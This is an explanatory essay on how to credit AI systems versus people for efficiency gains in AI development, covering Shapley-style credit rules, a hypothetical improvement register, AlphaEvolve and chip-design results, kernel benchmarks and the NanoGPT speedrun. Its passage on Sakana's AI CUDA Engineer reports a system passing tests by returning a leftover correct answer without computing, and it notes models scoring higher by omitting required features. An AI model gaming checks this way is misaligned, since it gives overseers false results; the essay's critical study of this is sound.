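Fréchette and colleagues list four properties that only the Shapley value has in combination. The credits add up to the total. A contributor who never makes a difference gets nothing. Two contributors who always make the same difference get the same credit. And when two results are added together, each contributor's credit for the combined result is the sum of their credits for each. A company with many improvements needs this last property so that it can work out the credit for each change separately and then add up the log gains over the year, as long as the changes don't interact.

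The choice of rule can change the ranking of real contributors. In one category of the puzzle contest, the program with the highest Shapley value solved no puzzle that every rival failed to solve, so the but-for rule would give it almost no credit. But it solved many puzzles that only a few others could. The program that solved the most puzzles on its own came second by Shapley value.

The number of measurements needed grows quickly with the number of contributors. Two contributors require three measurements and ten require 1,023, one for every possible team. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses a shortcut when training groups of AI agents to work together. It scores each worker agent by the difference between the result with that agent and the result without it, and gives the planning agent a fraction of the workers' average positive score. The paper presents this as an approximation to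 the Shapley value. For any single run, however, the workers' score is but-for credit and has the faults described above.

A less obvious problem is that the split depends on who counts as one contributor. *Shapley values* gives the example of a hypothetical charity that reminds people to use a government's vaccination programme. If the government is counted as one contributor, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations. If it is counted as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's credit falls to about 45,000, even though everyone does the same work.

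The mixed team's split also depends on how its members are counted. Suppose its human side consists of a researcher and an engineer who can add nothing without each other. Counting them separately lowers AI's credit from 41% to 34%. If the AI side instead consists of two agents that are both needed, counting those separately raises it to 48%. Dividing the human side into more and more indispensable members pushes AI's credit towards 20%, and dividing the AI side pushes it towards 61%, so a company could get almost any number between the two by changing how it counts contributors. The obvious remedy is to treat all the people as one contributor and all the AI systems as another, and to keep this grouping every year.

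#### When the order is known

The ordinary Shapley value averages over all orders, which seems odd when the dates of invention are known. In *Quantifying Algorithmic Improvements over Time*, Kotthoff, Fréchette and colleagues (2018) average only over orders that fit those dates. They apply this to quicksort, a sorting method that programmers have been refining since 1961. The 2009 variant is the fastest, and the ordinary Shapley value ranks it first. When only orders that fit the dates are counted, most of the credit goes to a 1961 variant, which improved most on what existed before it, and the 2009 variant ranks in the middle.

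Kotthoff and colleagues argue that the dated rule is fairer when new methods are adjustments of old ones. But in the mixed-team example, it gives AI 61% of the credit if the engineers reached 1.2 before the agents joined them, and 20% if the agents reached 1.1 first. The company could triple AI's share just by letting the engineers start. The rule is therefore better suited to separate discoveries that build on one another, where the dates are a fact about the research, than to people and AI working on one change.

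#### What the rules reward

Once a company publishes a share, its staff may start to treat it as a target. *Shapley values* gives an example of how pursuing but-for credit can lead to a worse outcome. Two donors can either jointly fund one project worth 15 units or each fund a separate project worth 10. Each donor can claim all 15 units for the joint project but only 10 for a separate one, so both prefer the joint project, although the separate projects are worth 20 in total. The essay argues informally that people who maximise their Shapley value instead would also maximise the total value.

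This doesn't hold when contributors can choose among several ways of getting the same result. In *It Pays to Brag?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) consider a creator who can either make something poor alone or make something far better that rests entirely on another person's earlier work. The Shapley value gives the creator all the credit for the poor option and none for the better one, so the creator chooses the poor one. They prove that no rule can avoid this if it distributes all the credit, gives none to those who could never have contributed, and gives no extra credit for overlap. A company that rewarded its teams for a high AI share would face the same problem. A team might have agents rewrite a piece of software for a gain of 1.02 when it could have adopted a version written by people with a gain of 1.10.

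Doron-Arad and Mossel find a rule that rewards the better choice. It splits the value equally among everyone who could have contributed by any route, whether or not that route was used. But under this rule, AI would get half the credit for a discovery made entirely by people because it could have helped with a different version. It seems better to keep the Shapley value and not tie anyone's bonus to it.

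### Credit for time saved

Many efficiency gains would have turned up sooner or later anyway. One can therefore credit AI only with the time by which it brought a discovery forward. If people would have made the same improvement d months later, and the company adds up its gains over a period of T months, then:

c = d ÷ T, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose an AI agent finds a faster kernel in January that engineers would have found in April. Over a year, the company has the saving for three extra months, so AI gets credit for 25% of the log gain and people get credit for the other 75%, even though they didn't make the discovery.

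This rule handles the calculus example fairly well, since Newton would get credit for however long Leibniz took to catch up. It is also the only one of these rules that takes speed into account. But the result depends heavily on T. Saving three months gives AI all the credit when T is three months and 5% when T is five years. Saving time also leads to lasting faster progress only if the lead keeps growing. If AI brought every discovery forward by exactly three months, the company would stay three months ahead of where it would have been, but after the initial jump it would progress no faster than before.

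The main difficulty is estimating d, and the age of a problem is a poor guide to it. The mathematician Terence Tao keeps a public list of AI contributions to the Erdős problems, a large set of questions posed by Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder, Tao warns that the problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and that nobody has seriously studied many of the easier ones. A problem that stayed open for 50 years may have needed only an afternoon's work, and neglected kernels are probably similar.

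A company that doesn't know when its engineers would have found a particular change can still convert the size of the gain into time. The agents raised the mixed team's result from 1.2 to 1.6, a factor of 1.33. A gain of that size takes about three months at the 3-fold yearly progress that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses in its own calculation, and about six weeks at Epoch AI's 10-fold. This assumes that the company would otherwise have kept improving at the usual pace, by whatever route.

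### Where "AI" begins

Applying any of these rules requires distinguishing AI systems from ordinary tools. Engineers have long used automatic tuning, in which a person lists possible settings for a kernel and a program measures them and keeps the fastest. Evolutionary search makes random changes to a design, keeps the best versions and changes those again, so it can produce a design nobody listed. An agent built on a language model can read the code, guess why it is slow and write a new version. AlphaEvolve runs an evolutionary search in which language models write the changes.

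Scales of autonomy don't determine how to divide credit between people and AI. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) defines six levels. At level 0, AI is an ordinary tool that carries out the calculations and searches people request. At level 3, a system working on a question people have set chooses and runs experiments, analyses the results and updates a model. A tuning program that uses its earlier timings to decide what to try next fits both descriptions.

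The share is meant to show whether better AI leads to better AI, so a sensible test for crediting a tool's discoveries to AI is whether the tool would find more if the AI models behind it improved. AlphaEvolve and coding agents should pass because language models generate their suggestions, while classical tuning and evolutionary search with random changes fail, even when their results are good. The share needs some limit like this to be meaningful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that almost any technology qualifies if self-improvement only means that a technology contributes to its own improvement. By an equally loose standard, compilers would have given "AI" a large share of efficiency gains decades ago.

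Credit is harder to split when an earlier AI system built one of the tools. Suppose an agent wrote a program last year that finds slow code, and this year an engineer uses it to find a kernel worth fixing. If the old agent gets some of the credit, the people who wrote the text its model learned from should get some too, and there would be no clear place to stop. Tian and Narayanan consider it generally unnecessary to trace who originated every preceding idea. It makes sense to apply the same limit here, crediting only the work done on this change and recording where the tools came from in case someone wants to count differently.

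AI can also contribute to an improvement without discovering it. If a researcher decides to train a small model on text written by a larger one, the larger model supplies the training data, but the researcher discovered the improvement. If an AI agent worked out which kind of text to generate, the agent deserves credit. Better data probably accounts for much of recent progress, and AI now writes some of that data, so counting AI-written data as an AI discovery could greatly inflate AI's share.

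### What a register of improvements would record

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks AI companies for the share of technical advances that AI produced. The most direct way to calculate this share is to apply a credit rule to every entry in a register of improvements.

Each entry would start with the change, the date and the size of the gain, along with the scale, target and older method used in the comparison. The company would measure the size by ablation when it adopts the change, preferably with an error range. New training methods take far more compute to test than kernels, so the sizes of the largest gains are likely to be the least certain.

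The entry would then record the origin of the change at each stage. *Recursive Reasoning Exploration* (2026), which designs a shared record for mathematical research by people and AI, keeps separate attributions for formulating the problem, drafting the argument, implementing it, checking it, interpreting it and accepting it. It also records who performed an action separately from who wrote any material they brought in. Both ideas carry over easily. With a person or system named at each stage, readers can apply the proposer rule, the stage rule or a 50-50 split to the same register. Another field would give the type of tool, so that readers can also choose which tools count as AI. The last field would hold the company's best guess, made at the time of the change, at how long people would have taken without AI.

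Much of this information could come from logs. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems leave extensive records, which makes their work easier to audit than people's. But this also biases the register toward AI, because an agent's every attempt is logged, while a researcher's idea may have come up over lunch. Jiyan He's team found a partial solution by connecting its agent platform to its regular meetings, where the software records the discussion and passes tasks on to agents. A company that did this could look up who first suggested a change.

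Logs can also miss AI's influence. Research cited in *When No One Owns the Judgment* suggests that AI has little effect on a project's overall direction but a larger one on small decisions, and that users don't always notice. An engineer may read a model's suggestions one day and have an idea that seems to be their own the next, and a log won't show whether the suggestions led to it. The register could at least follow Tian and Narayanan, who put an asterisk beside any role they inferred without finding documentation.

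### A register with five entries

Here is a hypothetical register for one year. Its kernel and scheduling rule save about as much as the ones AlphaEvolve found for Google.

| Change | Who found it | Factor | Log gain | Part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster kernel | Agent | 1.01 | 0.010 | 2% |
| Better data filter | Researcher | 1.15 | 0.140 | 32% |
| New optimiser | Researcher's idea, tested by agents | 1.10 | 0.095 | 22% |
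| Scheduling rule | Automated search | 1.007 | 0.007 | 2% |
| New architecture | Researchers and agents together | 1.20 | 0.182 | 42% |
| All five | | 1.54 | 0.434 | 100% |

AI found two of the five changes without a human partner, so its share by count is 40%. Those two changes are small, so AI's share of the log gain is 4% if it gets credit only for changes it found alone. If the company splits credit for the optimiser and the architecture equally between people and AI, AI's share rises to 36%.

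The count is the worst of the three. Tao's list shows why, although it comes from mathematics, where nobody measures efficiency gains. AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column, according to an early tally in Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* In most cases they had found solutions already in the literature, but at least two solutions were original proofs with little human input. A count weights finding an existing solution the same as proving something new. In the register, it also weights the scheduling rule the same as an architecture change worth 26 times as much.

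Splitting the credit for joint work equally has some justification, because the Shapley value gives the same result when neither side could have achieved anything without the other. That may well be true of the architecture, but it probably isn't true of the optimiser, because the researcher could have tested the idea by hand, only more slowly. If so, the agents get no credit for the optimiser under the Shapley value, and AI's total falls from 36% to 25%. The agents' contribution to the optimiser was to save time, which only the time rule would count.

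How AI is defined matters much less in this register. If the automated search that found the scheduling rule used no language model and is therefore not counted as AI, AI's share drops from 36% to 34%. The definition would matter far more in a company whose gains came mainly from tuning.

An outside auditor could check a sample of the entries by repeating the ablations and reading the logs. Choosing entries in proportion to the logarithm of their gain would waste less effort than choosing them at random, because an error in the architecture's origin can shift AI's share by 42 percentage points, while one in the kernel's can shift it by only 2. Adding a few small entries would discourage careless or invented records. The auditor should also compare the product of all the gains, here 1.54, with the measured improvement in a complete training run, because a gap would mean that some changes are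 missing or some gains overlap.

AI's share could be anywhere from 4% to 68%, depending on how much of the two joint changes is credited to it. Better records of kernels would barely narrow that range. If the company could establish that AI deserved 41% of the credit for the architecture change, which was its Shapley value in the mixed team, the range would shrink to between 21% and 43%. To establish that, the company would have to give the same problem to people and agents who had not seen the answer.

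## What automated search over kernels, compilers and schedulers has contributed

Kernels and scheduling rules made up only 4% of the log gain in the invented register, but real ones are better documented than almost any other efficiency gain. An automated search records the programs it tries, so the origin of the winning program is clear, and engineers can measure the gain by timing the code before and after. Kernels and scheduling are therefore the most likely place to get a measured figure for AI's contribution.

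### The search loop

AlphaEvolve is the best documented of these systems. Once engineers have supplied the instructions, the starting code (which can be very crude) and the evaluator, and marked the part of the code that the system may change, the loop runs without them:

1. The system picks a program from its database and builds a prompt around it, adding other good programs and their scores.
2. A language model proposes an edit, usually as lines to find and lines to put in their place.
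3. The system applies the edit and compiles the new program.
4. The evaluator checks the answers and times the code. Small, cheap tests come first, so bad programs drop out early.
5. Correct programs with good scores go into the database, and the loop starts again.

Google DeepMind ran step 2 with two models, a fast one that produced many ideas and a stronger one that produced fewer but better ones. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* explains that the database keeps programs that differ in, for instance, length and complexity, as well as the fastest one, because otherwise the search would soon be stuck varying a single idea.

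Automated search leaves a more detailed record of how a result was found than most researchers could give of their own good ideas. For example, AlphaEvolve made 15 successive changes to produce a better program for finding ways to multiply matrices. Because the system stores programs with their scores, an engineer can go back and see which changes helped.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery, describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would steer the system toward valid solutions. A log of edits would omit this work because it starts too late. A company that wants to apply a stage-by-stage credit rule also needs a log of the changes people make to the evaluator and the instructions.

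The loop also requires a score that a computer can calculate, which Google DeepMind calls AlphaEvolve's main limitation. The evaluator can train a small AI model as a test, and the system can spend about 100 hours of computing on each candidate, but it cannot test a change that only helps in a very large training run. The cleanest data on AI's share therefore come from the work that suits AI best. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the related possibility that AI gets much better at certain kinds of optimisation but not at every kind of algorithmic improvement, which would limit any feedback loop.

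AlphaEvolve passes the test for counting as AI because it finds more when it uses better models. When Google DeepMind replaced its two models with a single small one on a matrix problem, the results got worse. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, did not benefit from larger models, so it would arguably fail the test even though a language model wrote its code.

### Before language models

Programmers have used computers to search for faster code since the 1980s, at first by trying every short program and later by making random edits. *Learning to Optimize Tensor Programs* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) brought machine learning into the search for faster AI kernels by training a model to predict how fast each version of a kernel would run, so the search had to time only the promising ones.

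*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaTensor, a system that searches for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. It uses reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. For 4 × 4 matrices in an arithmetic with only the numbers 0 and 1, AlphaTensor reduced the number of multiplications from 49 to 47. AlphaEvolve later found a method for 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers that needs 48, beating a record of 49 that had stood for 56 years. Fewer multiplications don't necessarily save time, because AI chips run the ordinary method very fast and the new methods need extra additions and more movement of data. Google DeepMind reports no saving in training time from the 48-multiplication method.

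AlphaDev used automated search to find faster sorting code. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues report that this code sorted very short lists up to 70% faster than the existing library, but lists of more than 250,000 items only about 1.7% faster. The code went into a standard library for the programming language C++, where anyone's program can use it.

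### A scheduling rule for Google's data centres

Google has a program called Borg that decides which of its machines runs each job. A machine can run out of memory while it still has free processors, and those processors then sit idle because no new job fits. AlphaEvolve's task was to find a better rule for ranking the machines that have room for a job. Starting from the rule Google was already using, it arrived at:

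score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the processor capacity the job needs, divided by what the machine has free, and m is the same ratio for memory. Borg favours the machine with the highest score. A machine scores −3 if the job would take half of its free processors and half of its free memory. A second machine, where the job would take half of the free processors but only a tenth of the free memory, scores −5.8. Borg places the job on the first machine because the second would be left with plenty of memory but too few free processors to use it.

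Of AlphaEvolve's results, the gain from its scheduling rule has the best evidence. Google DeepMind tested the rule in a simulator on recent workloads that the search had not seen, then deployed it across Google's fleet. Measurements after deployment agreed with the simulator, showing that the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. This figure covers the whole fleet, so no Amdahl calculation is needed to convert a gain in one component into an overall gain.

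It is less clear how much of the gain counts as an AI efficiency gain, because Google's machines also run Search, YouTube and much else, and Google DeepMind doesn't say how much of the recovered capacity went to AI. If AI jobs got the average saving, the log gain is 0.007.

People reduced the problem to a form the system could work on, built the simulator and managed the rollout. The paper's acknowledgements list five people who led this application together and three more who made significant contributions. According to the paper, Google preferred AlphaEvolve to an approach based on deep reinforcement learning, partly because engineers can read and debug a formula. People also made that choice, which probably helps explain why the rule was put into use at all.

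### Checking the 23% and the 1%

The Gemini kernel has both a local and a whole-system figure, which makes it possible to check one against the other. Let f be the part of the training time that the kernel took before the change. "23% faster" can mean two things:

- The kernel does 1.23 times as much work per second. Its running time then falls by 1 − 1/1.23 = 18.7%, and f × 18.7% = 1% gives f = 5.3%.
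- The kernel's running time falls by 23%. Then f × 23% = 1%, and f = 4.3%.

The earlier estimate of a twentieth therefore holds up, since the kernel took about 4 to 5% of the training time. But the 1% saving is a rounded number, and if the true saving was anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, the kernel's share could be between 2% and 8%. Matrix multiplication as a whole takes up most of the time in training a large model, so this kernel must have handled only a small part of it, which is plausible because it is one custom kernel among many. Even if AlphaEvolve had cut the kernel's running time to zero, training would have been only about 5% shorter.

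AlphaEvolve had to find a rule for splitting a large matrix multiplication into tiles. The best tile size depends on the dimensions of the matrices, the chip's memory and the operations before and after. The comparison with the old rule was fair. Expert engineers had designed the old rule, so the baseline was strong. Google DeepMind collected matrix dimensions that its own staff were using, gave half of them to the search and kept the other half for the final test. The new rule can't change the answers because it changes only how the work is divided.

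How long engineers would have taken without AI is less certain. According to the paper, the search replaced "several months of dedicated engineering effort" with days of automated experiments, while Google DeepMind (2025) says "weeks" in its announcement of the system. If AI gets credit only for time saved, a lead of four months is worth 33% of the gain over a year, and a lead of six weeks is worth 12%. Both estimates may be wrong, since engineers had already worked on the rule that the search improved and had not found the extra 23%.

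### Attention and chip circuits

AlphaEvolve's other two results from 2025 are harder to turn into log gains. One was a speedup of the attention kernel, the code a transformer uses to relate each piece of text to the others. AlphaEvolve edited the kernel's compiler-generated low-level code. The kernel ran 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs ran 15% faster. The system compared each edit with the original on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

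Google DeepMind does not report a gain for the whole service. The attention speedup applies to one configuration of one model on one kind of chip. If attention took a tenth of that model's running time, the model would run about 2.5% faster, and if it took a fifth, about 5%. Either gain would be larger in log terms than the Gemini kernel's, but would apply only to that model.

The other result was a change to an arithmetic circuit in Google's own AI chips, the TPUs. Chip designers write circuits as text, in languages such as Verilog, and synthesis tools turn the text into a layout of logic gates. AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in the circuit's text, which engineers had already optimised heavily. The designers checked and accepted the change, but the synthesis tools, which run later, found the same saving on their own.

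The circuit shows why counting discoveries can mislead. AlphaEvolve gets full credit under the proposer rule because it proposed the change first, but it gets no but-for credit because the finished chip would have had the same saving without it. The change would still count as a discovery in a log of AI discoveries. We know that it added no saving only from the remark about the synthesis tools, which Google DeepMind did not have to publish.

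### What Google has reported since

In its May 2026 update, Google DeepMind describes AlphaEvolve as a core part of its infrastructure and a regular tool for designing the next TPUs. In two days, the system found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a task that used to take people months. It reduced write amplification in Google's Spanner database by 20%, so Spanner writes less extra data to storage for each request. It also provided ideas for compiler changes that made software take up nearly 9% less storage.

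The update lists impressive results but gives no newer figure to replace the 1%. Spanner's 20% is a saving in data written and the 9% is a saving in storage. Converting either into cheaper training or inference would require knowing a lot more about Google's costs. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, says in the update that AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went straight into the next TPU. This may be the circuit from 2025, in which case the synthesis tools had also found the saving. If it is a different circuit, the size of the saving is unknown.

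Google's customers have reported much larger gains. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models while also improving the model. Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, used it to train and run models of the forces between atoms roughly four times as fast. A doubling has a log gain of 0.69, about 70 times that of the Gemini kernel. The difference probably arose because Google's engineers had already spent years making Gemini's training efficient, which left less room for improvement than at Klarna.

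Only the scheduling rule and the Gemini kernel have whole-system figures, and their combined log gain is 0.017. Even if both fell in the same year and all the credit goes to AI, that is 0.7% of the year's total at Epoch AI's tenfold rate, or 1.9% at GovAI's pooled rate of 2.5-fold. This is a lower bound, since AlphaEvolve has surely found more, and field-wide rates may not apply to Google. As a rough upper bound on this sort of improvement, if agents made *every* operation in training 23% faster, the log gain would be 0.21, about 9% of the total in a tenfold year. In 2025 Google DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said that the loop from one version of AlphaEvolve to the next took months.

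### Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and AMD

*KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a Meta system, similar to AlphaEvolve, that writes kernels for the models that choose what people see on Meta's services. Much of the benefit is saved labour, because Meta runs these models on several makes of chip and each make needs its own kernels. Development time fell from weeks to hours.

Nvidia also reports large savings in design labour. A chip design draws on a library of standard cells, small reusable circuits that engineers lay out again for each new manufacturing process. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*, a reinforcement learning system called NB-Cell now does this overnight on a single chip. That saves 80 person-months of work, but the resulting chip is no faster than it would be if engineers had laid out the same cells. Nvidia has also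 trained language models on its internal design documents, which spare senior engineers from explaining old designs to junior ones. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* reports that the company uses AI at five stages of design. Its chief scientist, Bill Dally, would like a model to design a new chip unattended in a couple of days, but that is still some way off.

OpenAI has used its models to improve the circuits themselves. *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, published in November 2026, describes improvements to Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip for running models, and to chips made by AMD. *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the main figures. The models redesigned one multiplier to take up about 15% less area and finish in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI estimates that all the models' changes together reduced the cell area of Jalapeño's vector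 unit by about 13% and that of its matrix unit by about 10%. Tests on the manufactured chip confirmed the changes.

OpenAI's models rewrote the code that describes important blocks of AMD's flagship graphics chip, which is also used for AI, and checked with standard design software that each block still did the same job. The best results improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by 14% in blocks that AMD had already heavily optimised. Some of the changes are in designs AMD recently sent for manufacture, and it plans to use others in later versions. AMD also confirmed improvements of less than 10% in blocks of its next flagship general-purpose processor.

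The 14% figure is the top of a range, applies only to certain blocks, and combines power, performance and area, so it doesn't mean 14% more speed. The headline of Ferreira (2026), *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, omits the first two qualifications, while 凤凰网 warns readers not to expect the same improvement from a whole chip. If the improved blocks took up a fifth of the chip and all of them improved by 14%, the overall gain would be under 3%.

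OpenAI also says that the AMD work achieved in under five months what usually takes about a year, which would be at least 2.4 times the usual pace on those blocks. This comparison doesn't separate the models' contribution to the improvement from that of the engineers who worked with them.

| System and task | Local gain | Whole-system gain | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, scheduling | Beat the existing rule in a simulator | 0.7% of Google's computing | Framed the problem, built the simulator, managed the rollout |
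| AlphaEvolve, Gemini kernel | 23% faster | 1% less training time | Chose the task, wrote the old rule and the evaluator |
| AlphaEvolve, attention kernel | 32% faster | No figure | Chose the configuration, confirmed that the code was correct |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 TPU circuit | Unnecessary bits removed | None, as synthesis tools found the same saving | Checked the change |
| AlphaEvolve, Spanner | 20% less write amplification | No figure | Not described |
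| Nvidia's NB-Cell | Overnight instead of 80 months of work | Saves labour only | Built the system |
| OpenAI, Jalapeño | 13% and 10% less cell area in two units | No figure | Designed the chip with the models' help |
| OpenAI with AMD | Up to 14% better PPA in some blocks | No figure | Made the original blocks, verified and adopted the changes |

If an infrastructure gain means a better use of *given* hardware, the chip designs don't belong in AI's share of efficiency gains, because they improve the hardware itself. They still matter to anyone worried about AI speeding itself up, because cheaper computation contributes to that too, so a company should list them in the register but total them separately. Their benefits also arrive later, since a change to a circuit can't be used until the chip is made, whereas a kernel can be in use the day after an agent finds it.

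Most kernel work at these companies probably still involves a person. At an event in July 2026, AMD and OpenAI discussed how OpenAI writes software for AMD's chips. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, was already strong at helping engineers write kernels in Triton, a language for that purpose. But StorageNewsletter reports that expert engineers were still putting substantial effort into turning new models into efficient kernels and system settings, and that the two companies were working on agents that could take over more of this work.

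### Tests of kernel writing

Company reports cover only the successes, so tests that also count failures are useful. The best-known is KernelBench (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which has 250 tasks ranging from single operations to complete model architectures. For each task, an AI model gets code written in PyTorch, a standard library for building AI models, and has to write a faster version that gives the same results. The main score is the percentage of tasks on which the new code is correct and faster than the original.

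The best models in early 2025 managed this on fewer than 20% of the tasks. Much of the difficulty was in writing correct code, and models quickly got past that once they could try again. In *Automating GPU Kernel Generation with DeepSeek-R1 and Inference Time Scaling* (2025), Nvidia's engineers reported that a model run in a loop with a checker for about 15 minutes per problem produced correct code for all of the simplest tasks and 96% of the next level. By the end of that year, Meta's KernelEvolve was producing correct code for all 250 tasks. Correct code may still be slow, so speed has to be measured separately. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) discarded some flawed tasks and found that the best model with a simple loop made the code 1.8 times as fast on average. Models have improved a lot since then, so these figures should not be taken as the current state of the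 art.

Anthropic's own test shows the improvement more clearly because the company repeats the test with every new model. Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

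The natural logarithm of Claude's 52-fold gain is 3.95, compared with 2.30 for a tenfold yearly gain across the field. Entering this result in a register would therefore credit Claude with more than a year and a half of the field's progress. The number often appears in discussions of how much AI contributes to its own development, but it can't be used this way, for a reason that isn't obvious at first.

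Each model starts again from the same slow code, so when the next model reaches a 60-fold speedup, it won't add to the earlier 52-fold one. The 52-fold speedup also did not make any of Anthropic's work 52 times more efficient. The test measures how capable Claude is at this kind of search. It is good evidence that this ability grew very fast, by a factor of about 17 in eleven months, but almost no evidence of how many gains remained to be found in Anthropic's real training code.

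The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks. The 4x speedup is what a researcher gets in an afternoon or a working day, and Anthropic doesn't say what a good kernel engineer would reach in a month. How much credit Claude deserves depends heavily on that missing figure. If it were 40x, Claude would mostly be saving time, whereas if it were 6x, Claude would be finding things that people don't.

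### Why the local numbers are too high

Weak baselines are probably the biggest reason. In the results above, the gain shrinks as the original code gets better, from 52 times for Anthropic's test code to 2 times for Klarna's model and 1% for Gemini. These results measure different things, so the exact ratios mean little, but the direction is what one would expect. KernelBench has a similar weakness, because it compares new kernels with ordinary PyTorch code, and a company that cares about speed would already be using something faster. A register should compare new code with the code the company would otherwise have run that day.

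Faulty checks can do more damage than weak baselines, because the gain may not exist at all. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that wrote kernels for Nvidia's chips. Sakana said it made common operations 10 to 100 times faster. Outside programmers found that one kernel, supposedly 150 times faster than the original, was about three times slower. The system had found a flaw in the testing code. In some cases the correct answer was still in memory from an earlier step, and the kernel could pass by returning it without doing the calculation. Sakana acknowledged the error and said it would revise its results.

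A register that had accepted Sakana's claim would have recorded a log gain of 5.0 when the true figure was −1.1. This error could have happened without anyone at Sakana acting in bad faith. A search that tries thousands of programs and keeps the highest scorers will also find the evaluator's mistakes, and exploiting a mistake usually produces a larger measured speedup than real optimization does. More capable searches therefore need better evaluators. Gains that look too large deserve the most suspicion, and they would also dominate the sum.

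Some AlphaEvolve projects avoided this problem by limiting what the system could change. It could change how Google's kernel divided up the work, but not the arithmetic. It could rank the machines available for a job, but not send the job to a machine without room for it. Where it could change the calculation itself, as in the attention kernel, Google DeepMind had people confirm the final version.

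A check can also miss a requirement that the test's designers didn't think to include. OpenAI tested its models on two small open-source processor designs, over 9,881 scored runs. 凤凰网 reports that the models scored higher when they designed a processor from a written description than when they improved an existing design. A model starting from the description could leave out features such as performance counters and some extra instructions, which may explain part of the advantage. OpenAI pointed this out and plans stricter requirements.

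Measuring a kernel under narrow conditions also inflates its gain. A kernel's speed depends on the dimensions of the matrices it gets, and a search that is run on only one set of dimensions will tune the code to them. Suppose an agent doubles a kernel's speed for dimensions that account for a tenth of the kernel's running time. The kernel's total time falls by 5%. If the kernel takes 5% of a training run, the run gets 0.25% shorter, which is a log gain of 0.0025. Google's average speedup over dimensions not used in the search is therefore a much better figure to record than the largest single speedup.

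Many of these gains shrink or disappear when the chip or the model changes. The best tile size for one chip may be a poor choice for the next, and AlphaEvolve's edits to the attention kernel apply to code that the compiler produced for one model on one kind of chip. Algorithmic gains tend to last longer. People invented the transformer in 2017, and developers still benefit from it on chips that didn't exist then.

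AI's share of efficiency gains can depend on how long one waits before measuring it. If agents find infrastructure gains worth 0.10 in a year and people find algorithmic gains worth 0.30, AI's share is 25%. If half of the agents' gains vanish when the company replaces its chips, AI's share of the gains still in use falls to 14%. Agents could soon recover the lost half if they need days instead of months to do so, but a register that counts the same 0.05 again on every new chip would show AI's contribution growing when the agents were only replacing lost gains. The easiest remedy is to record which chip and model each gain depends on, and to measure the old gains again whenever either changes.

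## What public speed contests and controlled tests show about who finds improvements

Public speed contests record improvements found by both people and AI agents. Anyone can enter, and some recent winners have been AI agents. The organisers publish every winning change with its author and its effect. Google's reports on AlphaEvolve, by contrast, leave out what the company's engineers found without AI, so they can't be used to calculate AI's share of the improvements.

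### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best-documented contest is the NanoGPT speedrun, which Keller Jordan started in 2024. Contestants train a language model with 124 million weights on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The clock stops when the loss on text held back from training falls to 3.28. Andrej Karpathy needed 45 minutes to reach that loss when he reproduced the smallest version of GPT-2, and his time became the first record.

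Trendshift's *AI prompts* reproduces the contest's rules. Contestants may not change the training text or use certain compiler settings that can take half an hour to prepare, and they must repeat the run enough times to show that the average loss is 3.28 or lower. They may change anything else, so a record can come from a better model design, a better optimiser or a faster kernel. It can't come from better data, which may be the largest source of recent progress, because everyone trains on the same text. Apart from that omission, the list of records is about as close to a public register of improvements as one can get.

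METR analysed the list in April 2026. By then 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. With help from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, METR's analyst graded each change by how non-obvious the idea was:

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | New research that others adopted widely | The Muon optimiser (record 3) |
| Deep | A novel idea, or a surprising use of one from elsewhere | Adding information about pairs of neighbouring pieces of text to each layer (record 62) |
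| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Changing the batch size in three phases (record 46) |
| Shallow | A setting changed or a library updated | A newer version of PyTorch (record 7) |

Shallow and moderate changes produced 21× of the 31× speedup, or 89% on a log scale. In record 12, for example, a contributor cut the time from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes by switching to a newly released library for the attention step. Most of the speedup also came from ideas from outside the contest. Techniques imported directly from papers and libraries account for 6.7×, adapted ones for 3.0×, and ideas invented within the contest for only 1.6×. Inventions became more common once contestants had caught up with published research, and made up a third of the records set after January 2025.

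The official history credits four of the 77 records to an AI agent together with a human co-contributor:

| Record | Agent | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge, from Hiverge AI | Better division of the work between chips, and gates on the shortcuts between layers |
| 60 | Locus, from Intology | A kernel that combines several steps of the loss calculation |
| 69 | Aster, from Aster Lab | Kernels that read and write memory more efficiently |
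| 72 | Station, from Dualverse AI | A higher minimum for the size of training steps, and a phase of training on shorter pieces of text |

Station also noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

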